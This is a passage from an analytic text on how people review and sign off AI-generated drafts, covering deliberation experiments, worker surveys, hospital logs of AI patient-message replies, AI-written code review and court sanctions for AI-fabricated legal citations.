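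Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. An AI system then drafted several group statements. Everyone ranked the statements and rated them, partly by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" People wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the system revised it, and they voted again. They knew that an algorithm had generated the statements.

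To compare the system with a person, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time and agreed with the AI's statements more strongly. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but the stronger agreement remained after the researchers controlled for length.

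This approval comes closer to real endorsement than most sign-offs do. Participants had just written down their own views, so they could compare the draft statement with them. They then read the statement, criticised it and said whether they agreed. None of them had chosen its words, but they knew what they were endorsing, by the standard of the official who checked the water notice.

The criticisms also made a difference. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked it better only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that wasn't given them. People ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher, so they were responding at least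 partly to what the text said, and not only to having been consulted.

Their agreement doesn't show that a statement described the group accurately, because each person had written in private and could judge only whether she agreed herself. She had no direct way of knowing if the system had left out an argument that two other members cared about. When 155 outside raters compared the AI's statements with the human mediators', they found the AI's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

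The system also generated many candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the winner of this simulated vote. Selecting for approval is a sensible way to find common ground, because a statement that everyone accepts is more or less what the group wants. Using the same method to draft replies to patients would be dangerous, because choosing the drafts doctors were most likely to send would favour fluent and reassuring ones, and the ketoacidosis reply could have scored well.

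Participants' opinions also shifted. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only exchanging views. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the system's own biases caused the shift. But reading the statements may have produced some of the final agreement, as in the autocomplete experiments, so participants' approval may not entirely reflect what they thought beforehand.

Nobody had to live with the result, either, whereas a committee that adopts a statement has to defend it to its members and may have to act on it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Two neighbours who rate the same paragraph highly have found a position they share without having to persuade each other of anything.

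### What workers say about checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office and professional work. The participants described 936 uses of AI and reported how much critical thinking they had done. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants for that kind of work.

Akgun and Toker (2026) explain in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that the survey distinguished three kinds of confidence. People who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's output reported more. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

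This fits Lijo's model, in which reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. But a link between confidence in AI and less thinking may reflect easy tasks rather than over-trust. People are likely to be confident in the AI when a task is easy, such as rewording a polite email, and easy tasks need less thought. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which outputs contained errors.

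The survey also took both measures from the same people. A worker who sees herself as careful may say that she is good at evaluating AI output and that she thought hard about it, even if neither is true. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people's confidence can come from the fluency of the AI's text rather than evidence of their own competence. If so, a polished draft could make a reviewer feel confident that she can judge it while giving her less reason to try.

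*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, asked workers more directly about skipping the check. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. More than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and more than half said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits from findings that make companies worry about how their staff use it.

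The 66% is a share of people, not of texts. An employee who signs 200 AI-drafted emails a month and skips the check on a few may count the same as one who never checks anything. The figure also doesn't distinguish an unread reply about a lunch booking from an unread safety report. It shows that skipping the check is common, but it can't be used to estimate how much unchecked text organisations release.

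BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States about receiving "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. Their September 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* reports that 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients have no reason to flatter the sender, so they are useful witnesses to poor work, but they are less reliable about whether AI produced it. People often mistake human writing for AI text, as the healthcare professionals in Kaur's study did, so some of what employees call workslop is probably a colleague's own bad writing.

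### Why people misreport

People may believe they checked a text when they didn't check it well. The physicians in Biro's study had edited many of the replies in which they left an error, and three-quarters of the physicians called the drafts safe to use. If a survey had asked whether they reviewed AI drafts before sending them, they could truthfully have said yes. "Review" can mean anything from reading for tone to comparing each number with a source, and few surveys define the term.

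How sure reviewers need to be before they feel they have checked enough may also depend on the text. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research by Ackerman in which the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less certain they needed to be of an answer to accept it. If reviewers do the same, they will be less confident when they stop checking a long report than when they stop checking a short email, but will say they checked both.

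Others know that they didn't check and have good reason not to say so. A lawyer or doctor who admits to signing an unread draft is admitting a breach of professional duty. People therefore probably overstate how much they check, and those who admit to not checking are more believable than those who deny it, because the admission counts against them.

Workers can have reasons to understate or overstate their AI use. Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, which gives workers a reason to hide it. But an employee whose manager sees AI use as a sign of initiative may exaggerate it. A company that compares two departments by survey could mistake a difference in what their managers reward for a difference in how the departments work.

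Careless answers are also a problem, especially when researchers pay people to take part online. Joshi and Vogel excluded 10 of the 41 people they recruited for their first experiment and 42 of the 198 for their third because of cheating or technical problems. They could detect cheating partly because their software logged every keystroke. Researchers who use a survey to ask people how they worked last month have no such record to compare with the answers.

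Researchers can reduce the pressure to lie by making sure that no individual answer reveals anything. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of four harmless work habits and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "I have sent an AI draft without reading it". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of people have sent an unread draft. The method needs a large sample, because people's other habits vary a lot, and it doesn't detect people who wrongly believe they read the draft.

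An employer could ask staff how often they sent AI drafts unchanged last month and compare their answers with the software's records. The comparison would show how well people remember their editing, but not whether they read the drafts they sent unchanged.

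## Records from hospitals and other workplaces

Hospital software records what clinicians do with AI drafts, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or admit. In published records from health systems at Stanford, in Colorado and in New York, clinicians discarded at least about four in five drafts. Rejecting so many drafts seems to contradict the laboratory finding that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty replies.

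### What the inbox logs

Clinicians at Stanford, much like those in San Diego, choose between the draft and a blank reply. Garcia and colleagues took four kinds of timed event from Stanford's log: viewing a message, starting a reply, starting it from the draft, and doing anything else with the message.

Tai-Seale and colleagues explain that the software in San Diego showed some messages without a draft because the draft wasn't ready within four minutes.

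A click on "Start Blank Reply" counts as a discarded draft, whether the clinician found a mistake in the draft or clicked out of habit.

### Three early pilots

Stanford's pilot lasted five weeks in July and August 2023 and covered 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Its headline use rate of 20% is the average of the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered three messages counts as much as someone who answered three hundred. Pooling the replies gives a lower rate of 14%. The clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each, or about 1,400 in total, and 9,621 replies had a draft available. Ten gastroenterology nurses used about a third of those 1,400 drafts.

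The average clinician took 260 seconds to read and answer a message before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be chance. A time saving would have been hard to detect, because only about one reply in nine began from a draft. Even if each draft had saved a full minute, the average would have fallen by about 7 seconds, far less than individual clinicians' averages changed between the two periods.

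Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell too. The pilot had no comparison group, and people who disliked the tool may have skipped the second survey. Clinicians used the drafts for one reply in nine, so the drafts alone seem unlikely to have reduced workload that much.

San Diego's pilot, also in 2023, had a stronger design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 others who never got them. Across 10,679 replies, they estimated that access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. Writing time didn't clearly change, although the replies became longer.

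Median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31, in the group that got drafts immediately. That is enough time to read perhaps 20 words, and the draft about the sore elbow had 103. Some physicians may have read drafts carefully while others ignored them, which a median wouldn't show. The drafts may not explain the whole increase. The median also rose from 25 seconds to 29 among the volunteers still waiting for the feature, compared with a rise of one second among colleagues who hadn't volunteered.

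*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covers nine clinics in Colorado between September 2023 and March 2024. The software drafted 21,323 replies, and staff used 2,596 of them (12%). The paper lists 166 users, but its figures for nurses, medical assistants and clinicians add up to 119, so an average per user would be unreliable.

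Nurses liked the Colorado drafts much more than physicians did. Of the 12 nurses who answered a survey, 11 said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Only five of those 43 agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits, and 12 thought the risk of giving incorrect information was minimal. English and colleagues suggest that physicians receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model to answer.

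### Ten months in New York

A later study covered more than 55,000 patient messages at NYU Langone Health from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians started from an AI draft 19.4% of the time when the software showed one. The rate rose modestly as the hospital improved its prompts.

| Where | Drafts used | Out of |
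|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 14%, or 20% as an average of clinicians | Replies with a draft available |
| Colorado | 12% | All drafts the software produced |
| New York | 19.4% | Cases where the software showed a draft |

The three rates have different denominators, so they don't show that New York's drafts were better than Colorado's. The rate also depends on who is in the pilot. In a trial by Afshar and colleagues, as summarised by Hu and colleagues, 27 physicians used 17.5% of drafts. Better prompts reduced thumbs-down ratings but didn't change how many drafts the physicians used. In a follow-up that added 17 nurses, the use rate was 35.8%.

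In New York, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, a difference of 7%. They chose which drafts to use, and probably used them for messages that were easier to answer. The 355 seconds may also include time spent reading and rejecting a draft, which clinicians wouldn't have to do in an inbox without drafts. NYU Tandon acknowledges that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving.

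Evidence from other live pilots is inconclusive. Guo and colleagues' scoping review of studies up to September 2025 found that clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden.

### An estimate of editing from Dartmouth

No clinician edited a draft in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), although news coverage of the Dartmouth study suggests that someone measured how much editing drafts need. The researchers started with 610,000 messages from the portal of a hospital that did not use AI drafts. They kept each patient message that had a written reply, which gave them 146,000 conversations from 10,105 patients, with one message and one reply per conversation.

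Nearly all of these conversations served as training data. The test used 700 patient messages. For 300 of them, the researchers compared AI drafts with the replies clinicians had sent. For the other 400, including 100 partly synthetic messages, nurses and other primary care clinicians wrote new replies for the study.

A language model trained for the purpose estimated the edits. It took each sentence of the clinician's reply and searched the draft for a passage that the clinician wouldn't have to rewrite. If M is the number of sentences with a match, A the number the clinician would have to add, and D the number she would have to delete, the score is

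2M / (2M + A + D)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in edits. But the formula compares the draft with a useless one of the same length, which the clinician would have to delete and replace entirely, rather than with an empty reply box.

Gemini's drafts look less useful when compared with writing a reply from scratch. About 43% of the sentences in the clinicians' replies had a match in the drafts, and about 20% of the drafts' content was usable. So for every ten sentences a clinician wanted to send, the draft supplied about four, along with roughly 17 that she would have to delete. The draft would save her time only if reading and deleting a sentence took less than a quarter as long as writing one.

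Real clinicians might edit much less than this. The method assumes that each clinician insists on the reply she would have written alone, but Chen's oncologists kept most of what was in GPT-4's drafts. Many of the unmatched sentences were probably acceptable. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24, so by this measure a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as Gemini's.

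The paper therefore estimates the number of edits and doesn't measure editing time. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, obscures this by saying the portal already used AI to draft replies, although it does say that future work will study the time doctors spend editing. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* goes further and reports that adapting the models reduced physicians' editing time by 26%.

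The study shows more clearly what the drafts left out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. The drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the clinicians. The clinicians wrote the new replies on a form with a separate box for each kind of content, which may have prompted them to ask more questions than they normally would, but the difference is still very large.

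In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who checked each sentence of that draft could find them all reasonable and send it without asking about pregnancy.

### Visit notes drafted from recordings

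At the University of California, Irvine, Guo and colleagues studied visit notes that 73 clinicians in 33 specialties had drafted with two AI systems between September 2024 and August 2025. They divided the changes in 200 notes into 713 edited passages and sorted these by subject, and a passage could belong to several categories.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
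| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Choice of terms | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

Most of the editing therefore concerned medical content, which is good evidence that these clinicians were doing more than improving the wording. They removed symptoms that seemed to have carried over from an earlier visit, corrected patients' names, and deleted drugs that weren't in the current plan.

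The 27.3% for medication isn't an error rate, because a clinician who adds a dose may be supplying a detail nobody said aloud during the visit rather than correcting the model. The categories also required judgement, and the eight people who applied them agreed only moderately.

A larger limitation is that Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. In the pilot of a similar system described earlier, physicians left 14.9% of notes exactly as the model wrote them. Any notes that nobody read would most likely be in this unedited group, which a study of edits excludes.

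Finding the errors that remain after signing requires comparing the signed note with what happened in the visit. A hospital that keeps recordings of visits could do this for AI-drafted notes. An independent clinician would listen to each recording, list the errors in the draft, and check which were still in the signed version. The clinician would have to leave out findings that the doctor saw or felt but didn't mention, because the recording can't confirm them.

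### Discarding drafts and finding errors

Clinicians can discard most drafts and still miss most errors in the ones they keep, because a doctor can discard a draft without checking it for errors. She only needs to see that it won't save her any work. One patient in the Colorado pilot wrote that she wanted to send her doctor a holiday basket and asked for an address. The model drafted a polite refusal, citing professional boundaries. A doctor who wanted the basket, or who preferred to decline in her own words, could reject that draft at a glance without knowing that the American Medical Association's code of ethics allows gifts in some circumstances.

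The New York results also suggest that clinicians choose drafts for their usefulness, since they more often used drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred a neutral tone, and support staff preferred a warmer one. A draft can have any of these qualities and still be wrong. In Biro's study, physicians sent the family of a child with ketoacidosis a reply about stomach viruses, which could have been short, readable and warm.

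The share of drafts that clinicians use does not show how many errors reach patients. Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain a serious error, and clinicians use 200. If they choose by tone and length alone, about 20 of the 200 will be faulty. If they also tend to avoid faulty drafts, perhaps eight will be. If they then miss errors at the rate found in the laboratory, about 13 errors will reach patients in the first case and five in the second. The use rate would be 20% in both cases, and would stay the same even if the clinicians caught every error.

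Discarding drafts probably removes some errors. An automated checker found fewer errors in the drafts clinicians used than in those they discarded, though not fewer failures to send a patient for urgent care. But even if clinicians are good at discarding bad drafts, that doesn't show how well they check the ones they use.

To measure how often clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies, a hospital would need four things for each reply that began from a draft: the patient's message, the chart as it was that day, the draft, and the reply the clinician sent. Independent clinicians could then look for errors in the draft and the sent reply without knowing which was which. Comparing the two would show what share of the draft's errors the reviewer removed and whether the reviewer added any. The sample would have to include unedited replies, and a matching set of replies written without drafts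 would show which mistakes clinicians make anyway.

The work is tedious but feasible. If 5% of the drafts that clinicians use contain a serious error, 1,000 of them would contain about 50. If clinicians caught a third of those errors, a sample of that size would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. The Colorado clinics used more than 2,000 drafts in seven months. The independent clinicians would need about 83 hours to go through 1,000 drafts and their replies once, at five minutes per pair.

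The access log in San Diego records timed actions in different parts of the medical record, so a hospital might be able to check whether a doctor opened the test results before sending a sentence about them. It couldn't check whether she understood them, and if she didn't open them, she might have remembered them from that morning.

Hospitals could also plant errors in live drafts, as researchers once slipped mammograms with cancer into routine screening. The software would have to stop each faulty reply after the clinician pressed "send" and before the patient saw it. Complaints and later corrections are easier to collect, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

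### When there is twice as much to review

AI drafts don't necessarily give doctors more messages to review, because patients decide how many need answering, but they can give reviewers at software companies more code to review. A programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged, or made part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as written by AI.

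The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

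The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

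The volume of pull requests, more than trust in AI, seems to be why people reviewed a smaller share of them. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others and received about 9% more human comments. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company may have applied the label to changes that differed in other ways. But the checking-time model would also predict that people would review a smaller share, since each minute spent on one pull request now kept more of the others waiting.

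A fall in quality should have led developers to submit more *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, but reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature. He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse. That seems right, because developers would have had to undo or repair much more of the new code if it had often failed in obvious ways.

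The steady rates can't show that reviewers were still catching errors. A merge rate depends partly on how strict the reviewers are, so it can hold steady while both the code and the checking get worse. The share of pull requests that weren't merged also rose from 9% to 15%, so this rate wasn't perfectly steady. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The number of failures can also grow while their share of all changes stays the same. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so developers undid more changes than before even though the percentage fell.

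Several explanations fit these records equally well. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may have caught few serious errors in the first place, so the company lost little by reducing it. Or there may be a growing number of errors that will take more than two weeks to appear. To tell which is right, the company would have to trace later failures to the pull requests that caused them, then compare pull requests that a person commented on with those a person approved without comment and those no person reviewed. It would also have to account for reviewers giving the riskiest changes the most attention.

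## Court filings and police reports signed by people who did not write them

Judges can order each lawyer who signed a brief to explain, under penalty of perjury, what they did before filing it. Several American judges have done so after finding legal authorities that a language model had invented. This power lets judges trace a false citation to the lawyers who signed the brief, whereas the software company had no easy way to trace a later failure to the colleague who approved the code.

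### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers filed in US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs a brief, files it or later relies on it certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious case for changing the law, and that evidence supports its factual claims. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* (Goble, 2026), a lawyer who signed under the 1938 version promised only that the filing had "good ground" behind it. The committee that writes the rules added the inquiry requirement in 1983 because the old version wasn't deterring abuse.

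Judges apply the rule objectively, asking whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. A lawyer who honestly believed that an invented case was real has still broken the rule if she didn't look it up. Signers also can't delegate the duty, so a signer who relied on a colleague is responsible for what the colleague missed. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a ruling from the federal trial court in eastern Pennsylvania, describes the signing lawyer as the "final auditor" of every legal and factual claim in the brief.

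The Supreme Court has said that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it is therefore making a false statement about herself even if every citation in it is correct, though judges almost never find out about such briefs.

### Five signatures on one brief

A patent dispute in Kansas offers an unusually clear comparison of different kinds of sign-off. Lexos Media accused the retailer Overstock of infringing its patents on changing the cursor image on a website. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony and to decide the case in its favour without a trial. Lexos's replies to both requests were due on 7 July 2025. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District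 of Kansas found on 2 February 2026 that all five lawyers who signed the replies had violated Rule 11.

Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, wrote the brief defending the expert. After writing a first draft on 28 June, he asked ChatGPT for cases that supported it and circulated the result to colleagues. For a second draft, he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request. He said he had meant to check the cases before filing, and either thought he had done so or was too distracted to notice that he hadn't. His mother and aunt were in hospital at the time, and both died that summer.

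The brief misused eleven cases. One of them, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, doesn't exist. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge in the Lexos case, had handled. The other ten are real, but seven don't contain the quotations the brief attributed to them, and three don't support the claims it cited them for. The brief cited *Liquid Dynamics* to show that courts admit experts who relied on a wrong definition. In that case, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert testimony because it relied on a wrong definition.

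Looking up each citation would have exposed *Hockett* and a wrong reference for one of the real cases. Searching for the quoted words would have exposed seven more. Discovering that the last two didn't support the argument required reading the decisions.

Seth's four co-signers didn't know that he had used ChatGPT. Michael Doell, a junior lawyer, had written other sections of the second brief. He added exhibit numbers and small typographical corrections to Seth's sections. Christopher Joe, who led the case and managed Doell's firm, never looked at either brief. Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer there, didn't look at them either. He was working on a different reply and was on holiday abroad on the filing date. David Cooper was the local counsel, a Kansas lawyer who has to sign and file for out-of-state lawyers. He received the briefs on the day they were due and read them in full. He didn't check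 any citations because none struck him as odd.

Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers and then set separate sanctions:

| Lawyer | What he did with the expert brief | Further sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Drafted it and didn't verify ChatGPT's citations | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the Kansas court, a report to his state disciplinary authorities, and a written procedure for checking citations |
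| Joe | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine and a written checking procedure for his firm |
| Kula | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine |
| Cooper | Read all of it but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Doell | Made minor edits | None |

### How the judge graded fault

Rule 11 limits sanctions to what is needed to deter a repetition, and the judge has to weigh each lawyer's relative fault. Robinson put most of the blame on Seth, who had used a tool he admitted he didn't understand and had let colleagues add their names without telling them. She accepted that he was sorry, but objected to his claim that he had personally drafted about 95% of the brief. Removing the false material shortened the brief by only about two pages, but it left only three case citations, none specific to the dispute. A word count, or the edit distance between the two versions, would greatly understate the importance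 of ChatGPT's contribution.

Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. Robinson thought this missed the point, because their violation was signing briefs they hadn't read. She wrote that they could have avoided the risk by not signing, and noted that neither man showed remorse. The firm's ban came with no training, enforcement or checking procedure, and it didn't bind outside lawyers such as Seth.

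Cooper had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier brief in the same case, so he knew his colleagues' citations could be wrong. But he acknowledged his duty and described how his firm was changing its practice. He had also decided not to act as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for 12 months. Robinson fined him a third of what she fined the two men who hadn't read the briefs.

Doell also violated the rule, since he signed without looking into the law that Seth relied on. Robinson released him from further sanctions because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Nobody had asked or expected him to check the arguments of a co-counsel with thirty years' experience, and neither of his supervisors had reviewed the briefs. The reasons for releasing him resemble the test for a moral crumple zone, in which blame depends on whether the reviewer had the authority and practical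 ability to intervene, but the finding that he broke the rule didn't depend on either.

Cooper had read the briefs, but he had also apologised and changed his practice, so the difference between the $3,000 and $1,000 fines can't be attributed to reading alone. Other judges have penalised similar conduct differently. Robinson lists an Oklahoma case in which a signer who didn't review the filing paid $1,000, the same as Cooper. Kearney describes a California case in which the lawyer who used ChatGPT without saying so paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000 because the signing firm had skipped its usual checks of other firms' work.

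Courts have also treated local counsel differently from Cooper. In Kearney's case, Jeffrey Goldin signed a brief for a New York lawyer without reading the case law, and at least eight of its citations were false. Kearney found that Goldin had violated Rule 11 but did not fine him. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but did not fine the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Also in Delaware, Choe-Groves (2026) warned a lawyer about future incidents but did not sanction him for filing AI-drafted arguments without proper review, citing his understanding of how serious the mistake was.

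Federal appeals courts disagree about how bad a lawyer's conduct must be before a judge can sanction it on her own initiative. Robinson needed to find only that the lawyers had acted unreasonably. The appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith if the lawyer can no longer withdraw or correct the paper. Under that test, Cooper might well have escaped a fine, because he read both briefs and believed them.

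### What each kind of review would have caught

The punishments varied, but not reading, reading without checking and making minor edits all left every false citation in place. In a log of the document, Doell's edits would have looked like evidence of human review, much like those of the physicians in Biro's study who edited a faulty reply but left the error in.

Cooper's failure best shows the limits of reading. He understood the argument, and it made sense. Reading the brief more slowly would probably not have helped, because an invented quotation is written to fit the sentence around it. He had to look up the cited cases. In terms of Lijo's model, no amount of rereading would have found these errors, but at five minutes a case, one person could have looked up all eleven in under an hour.

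The five signatures gave the court no more protection than Seth's alone. Cooper relied on Seth and Doell, Doell wasn't expected to question Seth, and Joe and Kula left the work to Seth. If all five had checked independently and each had caught half of the errors, only about 3% would have got past all of them.

The co-signers trusted an experienced colleague who they thought had written the brief, so automation bias can't explain why they missed the errors. That bias may explain Seth's conduct, although he says he never decided to trust ChatGPT and just failed to do the check he had planned.

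These accounts come from the lawyers themselves, who had licences and reputations to protect, and some lawyers have given courts false explanations despite the penalties for perjury. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the quotations came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Goble reports that a Massachusetts lawyer blamed his citation errors first on an earlier draft, then on typing mistakes and then on illness. The judge took him off the case and made his firm pay the opposing side's legal fees.

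### A firm that had a checking rule

A Delaware case tested whether a firm's policies can protect it when a partner ignores them. In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief after using an AI tool to draft and condense arguments for it. The other side pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases.

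In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order of 1 July, Vice Chancellor Lori Will notes, for example, that the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf usually have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. Rollo's side also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with them before going to the court, but Will answered that false citations leave nothing to negotiate.

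Her order shows how much a judge can demand to know about a sign-off. Rollo had to say who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, and what instructions the paralegal received for checking citations. He also had to say whether the paralegal's corrections were in the final version, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. None of the hospital studies described so far has that much information about a single reply.

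Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) summarises Will's ruling of 13 November, which spared the firm sanctions. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023 and, in July 2025, had adopted a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. By January 2026, more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. Rollo had to pay a $2,500 fine himself. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had been piloting the tool, which the firm hadn't approved for general use.

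Will accepted that senior lawyers routinely and properly leave citation checks to junior lawyers and paralegals, as Rollo had. But a signer who knows that a draft contains AI-generated text remains responsible for making sure that somebody has read the cases and that they support the claims in the brief.

The ruling gives firms a reason to adopt an AI policy and is sometimes used to sell such policies, but it doesn't show that they prevent errors. The court spared the firm because it had made reasonable efforts, even though those efforts failed to stop one of the people who knew most about the risk.

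A checking rule can also fail when a draft is revised after the check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version, which neither he nor the clerk had reviewed. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

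### Whether lawyers who stop drafting can still review

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in 2026 by the federal appeals court for the western states, two lawyers had signed briefs with legal arguments prepared by unlicensed law graduates. The lawyers acknowledged that they didn't ordinarily verify citations. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports that each received a $2,500 sanction and a six-month suspension, and must certify their use of AI for two years. The court found that the lawyers committed the violation when they signed and filed the briefs, and that using AI for research or drafting was not wrong in itself.

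Holding signers fully responsible works only if they can recognise a bad argument. Judge Arun Subramanian raised this concern on 29 September in *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case in New York. He had asked the defendant's lead lawyer whether unchecked AI use explained some doubtful quotations and a citation. He imposed no sanctions after hearing the answer, but called the episode a "wakeup call". He warned that relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development, suggested that people might write the first draft, and cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs just to save money.

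The law firm Duane Morris argues that junior lawyers learn what a sound argument looks like by searching for cases, reading them and working out what they mean. If AI does that work, they miss the training that would have made them good reviewers. The firm suggests that on important matters a lawyer should frame the issue and choose the authorities before AI produces any text, while routine work can start with an AI draft.

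The known cases offer little evidence so far for this worry about training. Seth had thirty years' experience, Cooper had practised in the Kansas court for 25 years, and Rollo was a senior partner. All three could have recognised the false citations if they had looked them up. Their cases suggest that experience doesn't make people check, but it could also be true that checking doesn't help people without experience. The damage to training would also take years to appear, because the lawyers who learned to draft with AI are still junior.

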